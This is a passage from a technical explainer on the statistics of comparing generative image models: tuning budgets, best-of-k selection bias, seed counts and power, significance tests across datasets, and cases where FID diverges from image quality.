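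Lucic and colleagues concluded that most of the models can reach similar scores with enough tuning, and said they found no evidence that any loss consistently beats NS GAN. Their table only partly supports this. On CelebA, the mean FIDs after tuning range from 30.0 to 65.6. WGAN has a lower mean FID than NS GAN on all four datasets, and on three of them the difference is at least seven standard errors. The study gives stronger evidence that tuning can matter more than the choice of loss. On CIFAR-10, WGAN's FID was 154.5 with its recommended settings and 55.2 after the search. A team that used WGAN with those recommended settings as its baseline could have beaten it with any of the other six losses after tuning them.

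### How the best FID depends on the tuning budget

A single tuned score does not show how much tuning it required. Lucic and colleagues therefore plotted the best FID against the *tuning budget*, the number of settings tried. For a budget of *k*, they randomly drew *k* of a loss's 100 runs with replacement and recorded the lowest FID. They repeated this 5,000 times and plotted the mean and standard deviation of these minimums.

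A small invented example shows why such curves can cross. Four possible settings of method P give FIDs of 20, 30, 40 and 50, and four settings of method Q give 24, 25, 26 and 27. The average lowest scores are:

| Settings tried | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 28.8 | 24.9 |
| 3 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| 4 | 23.8 | 24.4 |
| 10 | 20.6 | 24.1 |

Q is better with up to three tuning runs, and P is better with more. A paper that tunes P with ten runs and Q with one would report an FID of 20.6 for P and 25.5 for Q. That comparison exaggerates P's advantage at ten runs each and hides the fact that Q is better at one run each.

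In the real curves, Lucic and colleagues found that no loss clearly dominated, and that a worse loss with a large budget could beat a better one with a small budget. When the budget was small, they could not establish statistically significant differences. The curves become less reliable at the largest budgets because they depend on the few best runs out of 100 and can never go below the best one.

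Lucic and colleagues also tested a search that needed less compute. They used the results on Fashion-MNIST to choose narrower hyperparameter ranges, then drew 50 settings from them for every dataset. The narrower ranges worked well on the other datasets for NS GAN but less well for WGAN. Settings tuned on one dataset may therefore favour one of the compared models on another dataset.

The study used one fairly small architecture, and most of the losses were not designed for it. Kurach and colleagues extended the study to larger networks and images of 128 × 128 pixels, changing one component at a time. For example, they kept the loss and architecture fixed when they compared ways of regularising or normalising the discriminator. They tried 24 combinations of settings from the literature and up to 240 more from an automated search. They trained the models from five initialisations and took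 the median FID.

Spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer's weights to limit how much the layer can amplify its input, gave the most dependable improvement. It helped with both architectures tested, which performed about equally well. In one comparison, the gradient penalty from WGAN GP needed at least six settings to bring FID below 100, while spectral normalisation reached a lower score with two. The gradient penalty also benefited from more discriminator updates per generator update, and probably from another 100,000 training steps. Comparing the two methods at a fixed training length and update ratio therefore puts the gradient penalty at a disadvantage, even though both use the same values.

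Both studies are several years old, and their FIDs are far above those of current models. The size of the differences between losses may not carry over to diffusion models, but the effect of unequal tuning does, because it depends only on how much the scores vary.

### The advantage of choosing the best of several runs

How far the best of several equally good runs beats their average depends on the number of runs. Suppose a team trains *k* networks whose scores all come from the same bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports the lowest. On average, that score is

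$$\mathbb{E}[\text{lowest of } k] = \mu - d_k\,\sigma, \qquad d_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,k\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *x*, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve that lies to the left of *x*. The formula for *d<sub>k</sub>* gives the average of the highest of *k* draws, which is as far above the mean as the average of the lowest is below it. Any of the *k* draws can be the highest, which gives the factor *k*. If that draw equals *x*, the other *k* − 1 must all lie below *x*, which has probability Φ(*x*)<sup>*k*−1</sup>.

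The lower of two draws *a* and *b* equals their average minus half the distance between them. The difference *a* − *b* has a standard deviation of √2·σ, and the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 standard deviations. Half the distance is therefore 0.5 × 0.80 × 1.41σ ≈ 0.56σ on average.

Multiplying *d<sub>k</sub>* by the CoV gives the expected advantage in percent. The table uses the median CoV of the SiT networks, 1.3 percent, and the median for the BigGAN and StyleGAN2 recipes, 3.8 percent:

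| Runs to choose from | Advantage in standard deviations | At a CoV of 1.3% | At a CoV of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.4% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.3% | 9.5% |

If the team in cell 1 tried ten versions of its loss and trained the baseline once, it should expect a lead of 2.0 percent, the same as the gain it reported, without any real improvement. The expected lead falls to 0.9 percent if the baseline is the best of three runs, and to zero if it is the best of ten, provided both arms have the same spread. If the new method varies more between runs, it keeps an advantage even when both arms get the same number of runs. With equal means, the best of ten runs at a CoV of 3.8 percent is about 4 percent lower than the best of ten at 1.3 percent.

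This selection effect is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The candidates usually differ in quality, so selection also finds some real improvement. Suppose the true averages of ten settings vary by 1.3 percent, as much as the noise does. The winner will score about 2.8 percent below the average setting, but if the team trains it again with new seeds, they should expect it to score only about 1.4 percent below.

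The CIFAR-10 results of Liu and colleagues show why the number of variants matters. They tested four versions of their learned schedule, and the best had an FID of 1.803, which is 1.4 percent lower than EDM's 1.829. Under the assumptions above, the best of four equally good networks would lead by 1.3 percent on average. The advantage from selection is probably smaller here, because all four versions started from the same published network and so had the same initial weights. Without retraining, nobody can tell how much of the gain would remain.

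Selecting a checkpoint by FID also biases the reported score downward. Lucic and colleagues chose the lowest of four scores per run on MNIST and the lowest of 20 on CIFAR-10, using the same test images for choosing and reporting. Their comparison was still even because they treated every loss the same way. The comparison is uneven if a team reports the best checkpoint of its new method and the last checkpoint of its baseline. If 20 late checkpoints were equally good and the team scored each on fresh images, sampling noise of 0.4 percent alone would put the lowest score about 0.7 percent below their average. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on another fresh set of images removes this part of the advantage, but not the part that comes from stopping that particular run at a lucky moment.

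### What equal treatment requires

A new method needs its own tuning. The baseline's settings often come from years of work by many groups, and nobody has done that work for the new method. Using the baseline's learning rate for the new method could hide a real improvement, as EDM2's fiftyfold change in learning rate shows. The problems are tuning only one of the two methods and reporting the same score that was used to choose the settings.

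The baseline and the new method should get the same number of tuning trials, and both should have sensible search ranges. Failed runs, restarts and abandoned versions of the method all count as trials. The team should use the same rule to choose the best setting and checkpoint for both. It should then retrain both at their chosen settings with new seeds and compare only these new runs. This removes the effect of selecting a lucky run while keeping the real benefit of better settings.

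Equal numbers of trials put a method with more settings at a disadvantage, because it is harder to tune. Lucic and colleagues accept this as fair, since anyone who adopts the method will face the same difficulty. If one method takes seven times as long to train, as in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the team also has to decide whether to compare the best results from equal numbers of trials or from equal GPU hours.

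A baseline's published settings can replace a new tuning search only if the architecture, dataset and training length are the same as in the original work. Otherwise the baseline may be as poorly tuned as the model in row A of the EDM2 table.

A full search in all six cells of the invented table, with ten settings per arm, would take 120 training runs before any retraining. The team could instead tune both arms in cell 1 and use the same settings in the other five cells. Those five results would then be free of selection luck, as long as the team did not change the loss after seeing them. However, the settings may suit one arm better than the other on a new dataset, as they did for NS GAN and WGAN, so an arm that does worse in one of these cells may have poor settings rather than a poor method.

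## How many runs are needed, and how to combine several architectures and datasets

The gain in cell 1 is a difference between two scores, and each would change if the team trained again. To judge the gain, a reader needs the standard error of the difference, which depends on how much the scores vary between training runs and on the number of runs.

### The gap between two single runs

Suppose the team trains *n* networks per arm, each with its own training seed. If single scores have a standard deviation of σ, the average of *n* scores has a variance of σ²/*n*. Luck in either arm can widen or narrow the gap, so the variances of the two averages add:

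$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad \text{if } \sigma_A = \sigma_B = \sigma$$

If each recipe is trained once and the CoV is 1.3 percent, as measured for SiT, the standard error of the difference is 1.84 percent of the FID. When two recipes are equally good, 95 percent of gaps are smaller than 1.96 standard errors, so two single runs must differ by about 3.6 percent, or 0.54 at an FID of 15, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If the team scores each network on only one image set, sampling noise raises the threshold to about 3.8 percent.

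Dufour and colleagues give three different thresholds. Their abstract calls any gap below about 1.3 percent inconclusive, their advice to practitioners puts the limit at 2 percent, and their section on model size says that gains below 3 to 4 percent need confirmation with several seeds. The same formula shows how often chance alone produces gaps of these sizes:

| Gap between two single runs | Share of equally good pairs that differ by at least this much |
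|---|---|
| 1.3% | 48% |
| 2% | 28% |
| 3% | 10% |
| 3.6% | 5% |
| 4% | 3% |

The first threshold is one CoV, and the second is the upper end of the 1 to 2 percent band where most measured CoVs fell. Both work as quick filters because a gap below them is inconclusive. A gap just above them is still weak evidence, since more than a quarter of equally good pairs differ by 2 percent or more. Dufour and colleagues describe the third threshold as twice the CoV, which is 2.6 percent at their median and reaches 3 to 4 percent only for noisier recipes. Twice the CoV is the right limit for comparing one new network with a baseline whose average is known precisely. If the baseline also has only one run, the limit is √2 times as large.

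The same factor affects their other figures. They estimate that five seeds are enough to detect a gap of about 0.25 FID late in training, but if the baseline also has only five runs, the gap must be about 0.35. An interval of ±0.1 around one method's average takes 15 networks at an FID of 15, but the same interval for the difference between two methods takes about 30 networks per method.

### Runs needed to detect a given gain

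A strict threshold prevents false alarms, but it can also hide real gains. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a real gain of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80 percent. If the true gain δ is exactly 1.96 standard errors, bad luck pushes the measured gain below the threshold half the time. For 80 percent power, δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

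$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 15.7 \left(\frac{\mathrm{CoV}}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where δ is a percentage of the FID in the last expression. The table also uses 3.8 percent, the median CoV of the BigGAN and StyleGAN2 recipes:

| True gain | Runs per arm at a CoV of 1.3% | Runs per arm at a CoV of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 | 25 |
| 2% | 7 | 57 |
| 1% | 27 | 230 |
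| 0.67% (0.1 at an FID of 15) | 60 | 510 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. With one run per arm and a true gain of 2 percent, the measured gain would exceed the 3.6 percent threshold in only 19 percent of attempts. In those attempts, it would overstate the true gain by at least 80 percent.

These figures assume that the team knows the CoV beforehand. If it estimates the spread from the same runs, it needs about one more run per arm. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) describes how to plan such an experiment in deep reinforcement learning. The researcher first trains both methods a few times to estimate their spreads, then chooses the smallest difference worth detecting and calculates how many runs are needed to detect it. In the paper's example, five runs per method gave an inconclusive result, and the calculated risk of missing a difference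 of the observed size was 51 percent. Ten runs per method reduced the risk to 19 percent, and the difference became clear.

Their calculation can give too few runs if the first few happen to have similar scores. In one of their simulations, underestimating the spread by 40 percent cut the recommended number of runs from 17 to 7. They therefore advise using at least 20 runs per method to estimate the spread, and more runs in the final comparison than the calculation gives. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) similarly recommends about 20 runs for a difference of one standard deviation, where the formula above gives 16.

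*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) describes a recent case of low statistical power. In one environment, a new method did not differ significantly from its baselines in a test with five seeds, but it differed significantly from all of them in a test with 15. Simulations based on the original runs suggest that a test with five seeds would detect even a 1.5-fold difference only 33 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for ten seeds and 84 percent for 15.

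Extra training seeds do not average out every kind of luck. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, point out that runs with the same tuned settings share the luck of that one search. If ρ is the resulting correlation between runs, the variance of an average over *k* runs is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

and it never falls below ρσ². At ρ = 0.2, even unlimited training seeds are worth no more than five fully independent repetitions, each with its own search. In their experiments on classification and other prediction tasks, varying only the initial weights was worth at most about two such repetitions. Varying the data split, data order and other random choices as well was worth between two and 100, depending on the task.

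### Why three runs per arm are weak

With few runs, a team has to estimate the retraining spread as well as the average. Student's t distribution allows for the extra uncertainty with a larger critical value, the number of standard errors that a significant gap must exceed. For three runs per arm it is 2.78 instead of 1.96. The next table assumes that the observed spread happens to be exactly 1.3 percent. Its last column gives the 95 percent range for the true spread, as a multiple of the spread observed in one arm:

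| Runs per arm | Threshold if the CoV is known | Threshold if estimated from these runs | True spread ÷ observed spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | cannot be estimated | cannot be estimated |
| 3 | 2.1% | 2.9% | 0.5 to 6 |
| 5 | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| 25 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8 to 1.4 |

If three runs score 15.0, 15.1 and 15.2, their standard deviation is 0.1, but the true standard deviation across runs could be as large as 0.6. A small ± from three runs is therefore poor evidence that a method is stable. Small samples also underestimate the standard deviation on average, by about 11 percent for three runs and 6 percent for five.

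With three runs per arm and a coefficient of variation (CoV) known to be 1.3 percent, a team would detect a true 2 percent gain 47 percent of the time. If the team has to estimate the CoV from its own runs, this falls to about 30 percent. A reliable published CoV for the same recipe is therefore as useful as several extra training runs, but a CoV borrowed from a different model can make the test far too lenient.

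### Welch's test

A new method may vary more between runs than its baseline, as StyleGAN2 did with ADA. Welch's test allows for this by estimating each arm's spread separately. For averages x̄<sub>1</sub> and x̄<sub>2</sub>, standard deviations *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>, and *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> runs, it uses

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}, \qquad \nu \approx \frac{\left(s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_1^2/n_1)^2}{n_1 - 1} + \dfrac{(s_2^2/n_2)^2}{n_2 - 1}}$$

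The degrees of freedom ν determine which t distribution supplies the critical value.

Suppose the team in cell 1 trains five networks per arm. The baseline scores 14.8, 14.8, 15.0, 15.1 and 15.3, and the new loss scores 14.3, 14.6, 14.6, 14.9 and 15.1. The averages are again 15.0 and 14.7, and the standard deviations are 0.21 and 0.31. The standard error of the difference is √(0.045/5 + 0.095/5) = 0.167, so *t* is 0.3/0.167 = 1.8, with about seven degrees of freedom. The critical value is 2.36, so the gain isn't significant. Its 95 percent interval is −0.09 to 0.69, so the new loss could be slightly worse than the baseline or more than 4 percent better.

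The p-value of this result is about 0.12, meaning that two equally good methods would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 12% of the time. This is not the probability that the new loss is useless.

Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test over one based on bootstrap intervals. When they compared two groups of five runs of the same algorithm, both tests gave a false positive, with a p-value of 0.031 for Welch's test. When they repeatedly drew two groups of five at random from 42 runs of one algorithm, the bootstrap test gave a false positive about 10 percent of the time, and Welch's test slightly more than the intended 5 percent. They advise against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs and suggest a stricter significance level than 0.05 for Welch's test.

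### Sharing seeds between the two arms

A team can train both arms with the same list of training seeds and analyse the difference within each pair. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the condition under which this helps. If ρ is the correlation between the two arms' scores across seeds and both arms have the same spread, the standard error becomes

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

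A positive correlation reduces the error, a correlation of zero leaves it unchanged, and a negative one increases it.

Sharma tested pairing in a simulated economy of 100 households, comparing learned tax policies with and without a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient for wealth by 0.039. Pairing narrowed the 95 percent interval for that change from [−0.097, 0.018] to [−0.052, −0.027].

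Pairing may help less with image generators. When Dufour and colleagues changed the data order and training noise, the rankings of initial weights correlated at only 0.36 on average. They didn't measure how scores correlate between two different losses. If that correlation were also 0.36, pairing would shrink the standard error by 20 percent and reduce the number of runs needed per arm for a 1 percent gain from 27 to about 17.

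Pairing also has a drawback when runs are few. Three pairs give only three differences, which raises the critical value from 2.78 to 4.30. A paired test then has a lower threshold than an unpaired one only if the correlation between paired runs exceeds about 0.58. With five pairs, the correlation needs to exceed only about 0.31.

If the models being compared have different architectures, using the same seed does not give them matching initial weights. Bouthillier and colleagues say that pairing the weights would then help little but do no harm, and recommend pairing when in doubt. That advice fits experiments with many runs better than a comparison with three. They also give the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as σ<sub>A</sub> + σ<sub>B</sub>. For independent runs it is √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²), so their formula overstates the advantage of pairing.

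### The six cells together

The gains in the invented table are 2.0, 1.1, 3.4, −0.4, 0.8 and 2.6 percent. At a CoV of 1.3 percent, a single gain would have to reach 3.6 percent to be convincing, and none does. Their average is 1.6 percent, and averaging six independent gains reduces the standard error from 1.84 to 0.75 percent. The average is therefore 2.1 standard errors above zero, with a p-value of about 0.04.

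The team could instead estimate the noise from the six gains themselves. Three common tests do this in different ways:

| Test | What it uses | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | The size of every gain | 0.04 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | The direction and rank of every gain | 0.06 |
| Sign test | The direction only | 0.22 |

The t-test divides the average gain, 1.58 percent, by its standard error. The six gains have a standard deviation of 1.36 percent, so the standard error is 1.36/√6 = 0.56 percent and *t* is 2.85, with five degrees of freedom. The 95 percent interval for the average gain runs from 0.2 to 3.0 percent.

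For the signed-rank test, the team ranks the six changes by size, ignoring their signs. The only negative change, −0.4, is the smallest and gets rank 1. If the new loss had no effect, all 64 combinations of plus and minus signs would be equally likely. Only two combinations are at least as favourable to the new loss as the observed result, the one where all six changes are positive and the observed one, where all but the smallest are. Counting the two equally extreme combinations in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of 4/64, or about 0.06.

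The sign test's p-value is the probability that a fair coin gives at least five heads or at least five tails in six tosses, which is 14/64, or about 0.22.

The t-test gives the smallest p-value because it uses the most information and assumes a bell curve. The other two tests make weaker assumptions, but they cannot use how much smaller the only loss is than most of the gains. Choosing the test after seeing the three p-values would be another form of selection, so the team should name its test before training.

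If the team averages by architecture first, it gets 1.55, 1.50 and 1.70 percent for A, B and C. A t-test on these three numbers gives a p-value of 0.001. Retraining noise alone should make such averages vary by about 1.3 percent, so their close agreement is a coincidence that makes the p-value too small. Averaging by dataset instead gives 2.1 percent for X and 1.1 percent for Y, with a p-value of 0.19. The same six numbers can therefore look conclusive or weak, depending on what the team counts as an independent observation.

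### Picking out the best cell

An abstract might highlight the 3.4 percent gain in cell 3. If the new loss had no effect, one particular cell would show a gain that large with a probability of 3.2 percent. The chance that at least one of six independent cells would do so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.032)^6 \approx 0.18$$

A best result of 3.4 percent would thus appear in nearly one in five tables for a useless method.

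The Bonferroni correction limits this risk by dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons. For six cells, the level drops from 0.05 to 0.0083, and the gap needed for significance in a single cell rises from 3.6 to 4.9 percent. Holm's method is less strict after the first success, because it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here the smallest p-value is 0.06, in cell 3, so Holm's method stops at the first comparison.

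These corrections apply to claims about individual cells. If the team chose the average over all six cells as its main result in advance, it is making one comparison and needs no correction. If it tested five new losses against the baseline, it needs to correct for five comparisons of averages.

### What the average assumes

The p-value of 0.04 is valid only if the team reports every cell it ran. If it ran 12 cells with a loss that gives no real improvement and reported only the best six, their average gain would be about 1.4 percent, close to the 1.6 percent in the table.

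The calculation also assumes similar noise in every cell. Suppose architecture C is a GAN with a CoV of 3.8 percent and the other two have 1.3 percent. The standard error of the plain average rises from 0.75 to 1.41 percent, and its p-value rises to 0.26. The team can reduce the standard error by weighting each cell by the inverse of its variance, which gives a gain of 1.5 percent with a p-value of 0.09.

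The cells must also be independent. If the team tuned its loss once and used those settings in every cell, a lucky choice could raise all six gains. Shared training seeds or a peculiarity of one dataset could have a similar effect. A correlation of only 0.2 between the cells' errors raises the standard error of the average to 1.06 percent and the p-value to 0.14.

Finally, one average describes all six cells well only if the gain does not depend on the architecture or dataset. If the loss helps A by 4 percent and harms B by 1 percent, an average of 1.5 percent describes neither. One run per arm is not enough to separate such differences from retraining noise. The six gains vary slightly less than expected from noise alone, so there is no sign that the effect differs between cells, but moderate differences could easily go unnoticed.

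*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) describes an experiment that can separate these effects. The experiment trains two architectures on the same 30 seeds and tests every network repeatedly on the same set of maps. The analysis then splits the variance among the training seed, the map, their interaction, and evaluation noise. Map difficulty affects both architectures alike, so it cancels when they are compared on those maps, but it matters for a score on new ones. For image generators, the equivalent is several runs per arm in every cell. The team could then support a claim about these six cells, but results on two datasets would still be weak evidence about a third.

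If the gain is the same in every cell, spreading runs over several cells barely reduces statistical power. Detecting a gain of 1 percent takes 27 runs per arm in one cell, or five per arm in each of six cells. The second design takes 60 runs instead of 54, but gives some protection against a result that holds for only one architecture.

### Demšar's advice for several datasets

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends the signed-rank test over the paired t-test for comparing two methods on several datasets, for three reasons. Differences on different datasets may not be comparable in size. When there are few datasets, the t-test also needs the differences to be roughly normally distributed, and a small sample cannot show whether they are. Finally, one extreme result can distort the t-test's outcome.

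Expressing gains as percentages, as the invented table does, partly answers the first objection. Changing one cell illustrates the third. If the gain in cell 3 were 13.4 percent instead of 3.4, the average would double to 3.3 percent, but the t-test's p-value would rise from 0.04 to 0.18 because the outlier would more than double the standard deviation. The signed-rank test's p-value would stay at 0.06.

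Demšar also argues against counting only the wins that are individually significant. If one method beat another on all 1,000 datasets, each time by an insignificant margin, it would be absurd to attribute every win to chance. By the same reasoning, there could still be a real average gain in the invented table even if none of its cells is significant.

The advice suits large collections of datasets better than typical papers on image generation. Bouthillier and colleagues note that machine-learning papers often use only three to five datasets, which gives Demšar's tests very little power. With five datasets, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.06 for both the signed-rank and the sign test, so even five wins out of five are not significant at the 0.05 level, though Demšar's table of critical values lists them as significant. Bouthillier and colleagues point to an alternative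 by Dror and colleagues, who accept a new method only if it improves on every dataset after a correction for multiple comparisons. The invented loss fails that test because of cell 4.

The invented table also does not meet two of Demšar's conditions. The datasets should be independent, but the table's six cells come from only two datasets. The score on each dataset should also be reliable, which one training run cannot guarantee. Unreliable scores do not by themselves cause false alarms in the signed-rank test, but the noise they add reduces its power.

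Demšar later co-wrote two critiques of this approach. *Time for a change* (2016) points out that the usual procedure reduces each dataset to one average difference and discards the variation between runs. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) objects that the signed-rank test makes even a trivial difference significant if there are enough datasets, and can never show that two methods are practically equal. It proposes a model that analyses the runs on all datasets together and treats two methods as equivalent if their difference falls within a chosen range. This method raises fewer false alarms over tiny differences but is more likely to miss real ones. A team that considers gains below 0.5 percent irrelevant could set that as the range, although three runs per cell would still provide little information about each cell's noise.

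For three or more methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which compares their average ranks across datasets, followed by tests between individual methods. The result for two methods can then depend on which other methods are included. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations* (2023) avoids this by comparing each pair on its own. It also suggests replacing p-values with Bayesian probabilities that one method is meaningfully better, that the other is, or that they are practically equal. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) proposes declaring one method better if its estimated probability of beating the other on a dataset is at least 0.70. In one comparison, this rule showed no difference in 16 of 120 pairs that differed under Demšar's procedure.

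### The probability that one method beats another

Bouthillier and colleagues propose a test for a single task that asks how often a run of method A would beat a run of method B. They write this probability as P(A > B) and recommend the following procedure:

1. Train A and B the same number of times, with matching seeds where possible.
2. Pair the runs and calculate the share of pairs that A wins.
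3. Resample the pairs with replacement many times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of that share as a confidence interval.
4. Call the result significant if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5.
5. Call it meaningful as well if the upper end is above 0.75, and accept A as better only if both conditions hold.

The threshold of 0.75 separated noise from typical published improvements in their five case studies, but it corresponds to different FID gains for different recipes. For two independent runs with normally distributed scores, P(A > B) is the share of a standard normal distribution below δ/(√2σ), where δ is the true gain and σ is the standard deviation between runs. A probability of 0.75 therefore means a true gain of 1.2 percent at a CoV of 1.3 percent, and 3.6 percent at a CoV of 3.8 percent. A gain that meets the threshold for a stable recipe can fall below it for an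 unstable one, even if it would be equally useful on average.

In simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues with 50 runs per method, their P(A > B) test gave about 5 percent false positives and missed about 30 percent of meaningful improvements. Comparing single runs, with a threshold set to the average published improvement, gave about 10 percent false positives and missed about 75 percent. Comparing averages of 50 runs against that same threshold missed about 90 percent, because the threshold did not shrink as the averages became more precise. They acknowledge that a t-test would adjust the threshold. Their results are therefore good evidence against fixed thresholds, but they do not show that P(A > B) works better than Welch's test.

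"Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks" recommends at least 29 runs per method to keep the false positive and false negative rates at 5 percent. That number comes from a formula for the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every run of A with every run of B. The paper's own procedure compares each run with only one partner, so it uses less information. With 29 independent pairs, A must win at least 20 for the lower end of the confidence interval on its win probability to exceed 0.5. If A's true win probability is 0.75, that happens 83 percent of the time, which is below the intended 95 percent.

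The procedure is unsafe with three runs per arm. If A wins all three pairs, every resample also consists of three wins, so both ends of the interval are 1. The result then counts as significant and meaningful, even though two equally good methods would produce it in one of eight experiments. Colas and colleagues warn against bootstrap tests with fewer than 20 runs, and their warning applies to this test too.

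## When a lower FID does not mean better images

Even if the team in cell 1 retrained both arms many times and the new loss still gave a lower FID, 14.7 against 15.0, its images might look no better. FID can fall because of details that people ignore, because the mix of pictures has changed, or because someone trained the generator on FID itself.

### Matching ImageNet classes

A single linear layer turns the 2,048 Inception features into scores for the ImageNet classes, so the features mostly record what helps to tell those classes apart. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi et al. (2022) studied how this affects FID for photographs of faces, since ImageNet has no class for a face or a person. They added one generated image at a time to a set of 49,999 and traced which parts of the added image most influenced FID. On average, these parts lay outside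 the face, in areas with objects such as bow ties, seat belts and graduation caps.

They then lowered FID without improving any image. They took a StyleGAN2 network trained on the FFHQ faces and changed only which of its images they scored:

1. Generate 250,000 images and compute their Inception features.
2. Give every image a weight, and adjust the weights until the weighted mean and covariance give the lowest possible FID.
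3. Draw 50,000 images at random, with replacement, using the weights as probabilities.

FID fell from 5.63 to 1.82, or by 68 percent. The same distance, computed as a check with features from CLIP, fell by only 4 percent. CLIP learned to match images with captions, so it should share few of Inception's biases. Images with large weights had visible faults about as often as images with small weights. On four other datasets, FID fell by 44 to 73 percent and the CLIP version by 4.5 to 11 percent.

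A cruder selection also lowered FID. Images were chosen so that each ImageNet class was the classifier's top guess as often as it was for the real photographs, which required generating 800,000 to 1.5 million images. FID fell by 10 to 13 percent, but FID computed with CLIP features fell by less than 2 percent.

Nobody selects images this way in practice, but a generator can pick up the same shortcut in training. The discriminator of Projected FastGAN, a GAN, uses features from a classifier trained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared it with StyleGAN2 on faces:

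| | Projected FastGAN | StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 4.71 | 5.63 |
| Fréchet distance with CLIP features | 4.87 | 2.90 |
| Recall | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Projected FastGAN has a 16 percent lower FID than StyleGAN2, but its faces are visibly more distorted. Its designers had already found in a study with human raters that its faces tended to be worse and less varied. *BRICS* (2023) describes another comparison in which Projected GAN had the best FID and Inception Score but the worst Fréchet distance with CLIP features.

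### Comparing a score with human judgement

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, argue that common measures treat diffusion models unfairly. They list scores beside a human error rate, which is how often people were wrong about whether an image was real or generated. A higher rate means more convincing images. These are seven of their results for CIFAR-10, with Fréchet distances computed from DINOv2 features:

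| Generator | Human error rate | Fréchet distance (DINOv2) |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 17% | 1,089 |
| NVAE | 13% | 921 |
| LOGAN | 21% | 882 |
| MHGAN | 34% | 358 |
| ReACGAN | 34% | 353 |
| BigGAN | 39% | 327 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | 39% | 306 |

Over the whole range, a smaller Fréchet distance clearly goes with more convincing images, but the relationship is weaker when the difference between models is small. NVAE has a 15 percent smaller distance than WGAN-GP but fooled people less often. BigGAN and StyleGAN2-ADA differ by 6 percent in distance, and people were wrong about both equally often, with a margin of error of about one percentage point for each model.

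### Better single images with a higher FID

FID compares whole collections of images, so it can rise even when every image improves. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) found that using more sampling steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, raised both FID and the ImageReward score. ImageReward is a network that judges individual images and is trained to predict human preferences. According to *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), it matches human rankings better than FID does. Lee and Kim generated one image for each of 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and repeated this with 15 to 50 steps.

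To find out why, Lee and Kim split FID into parts. As noted earlier, FID is the average squared distance that points must move to turn one Gaussian cloud into the other. Each movement can be divided among perpendicular directions in feature space, just as a walk across a city can be divided into blocks north and blocks east:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \sum_k \mathrm{FD}(w_k), \qquad \mathrm{FD}(w) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(w^{\top}(x - T(x))\big)^2\Big]$$

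Here *x* is a point in the real cloud, *T(x)* is its destination, and *w* is a vector of length 1. The formula squares the part of the movement that lies along *w* and averages the result over all points.

Suppose images have only two features, sharpness and the number of objects, and the feature distributions of real and generated images differ only in their means. FID is then the sum of the squared gaps between the means. If the gaps are 1.0 in sharpness and 2.0 in the number of objects, FID is 1 + 4 = 5. A change in sampling makes the generated images sharper but leaves fewer objects in them, so the gaps become 0.9 and 2.2. FID rises to 0.81 + 4.84 = 5.65.

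The real case is similar. At 50 steps, FID was 14.6, and one of the 2,048 directions contributed 24 percent of it. To interpret this direction, Lee and Kim used CLIP to sort the COCO photographs by 24 concepts. The direction mainly runs from cluttered scenes to pictures of a single subject. The generated images were already simpler than the COCO photographs, and more steps made them simpler still. This direction accounted for two thirds of the rise in FID. This interpretation is only approximate. When Lee and Kim measured simplicity directly, without using the decomposition, it explained about two fifths of the rise.

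FID correctly reflected that the generated collection had moved away from COCO, but this does not show that the individual pictures had become worse. ImageReward has the opposite limitation, since it scores one image at a time and can't detect a loss of variety.

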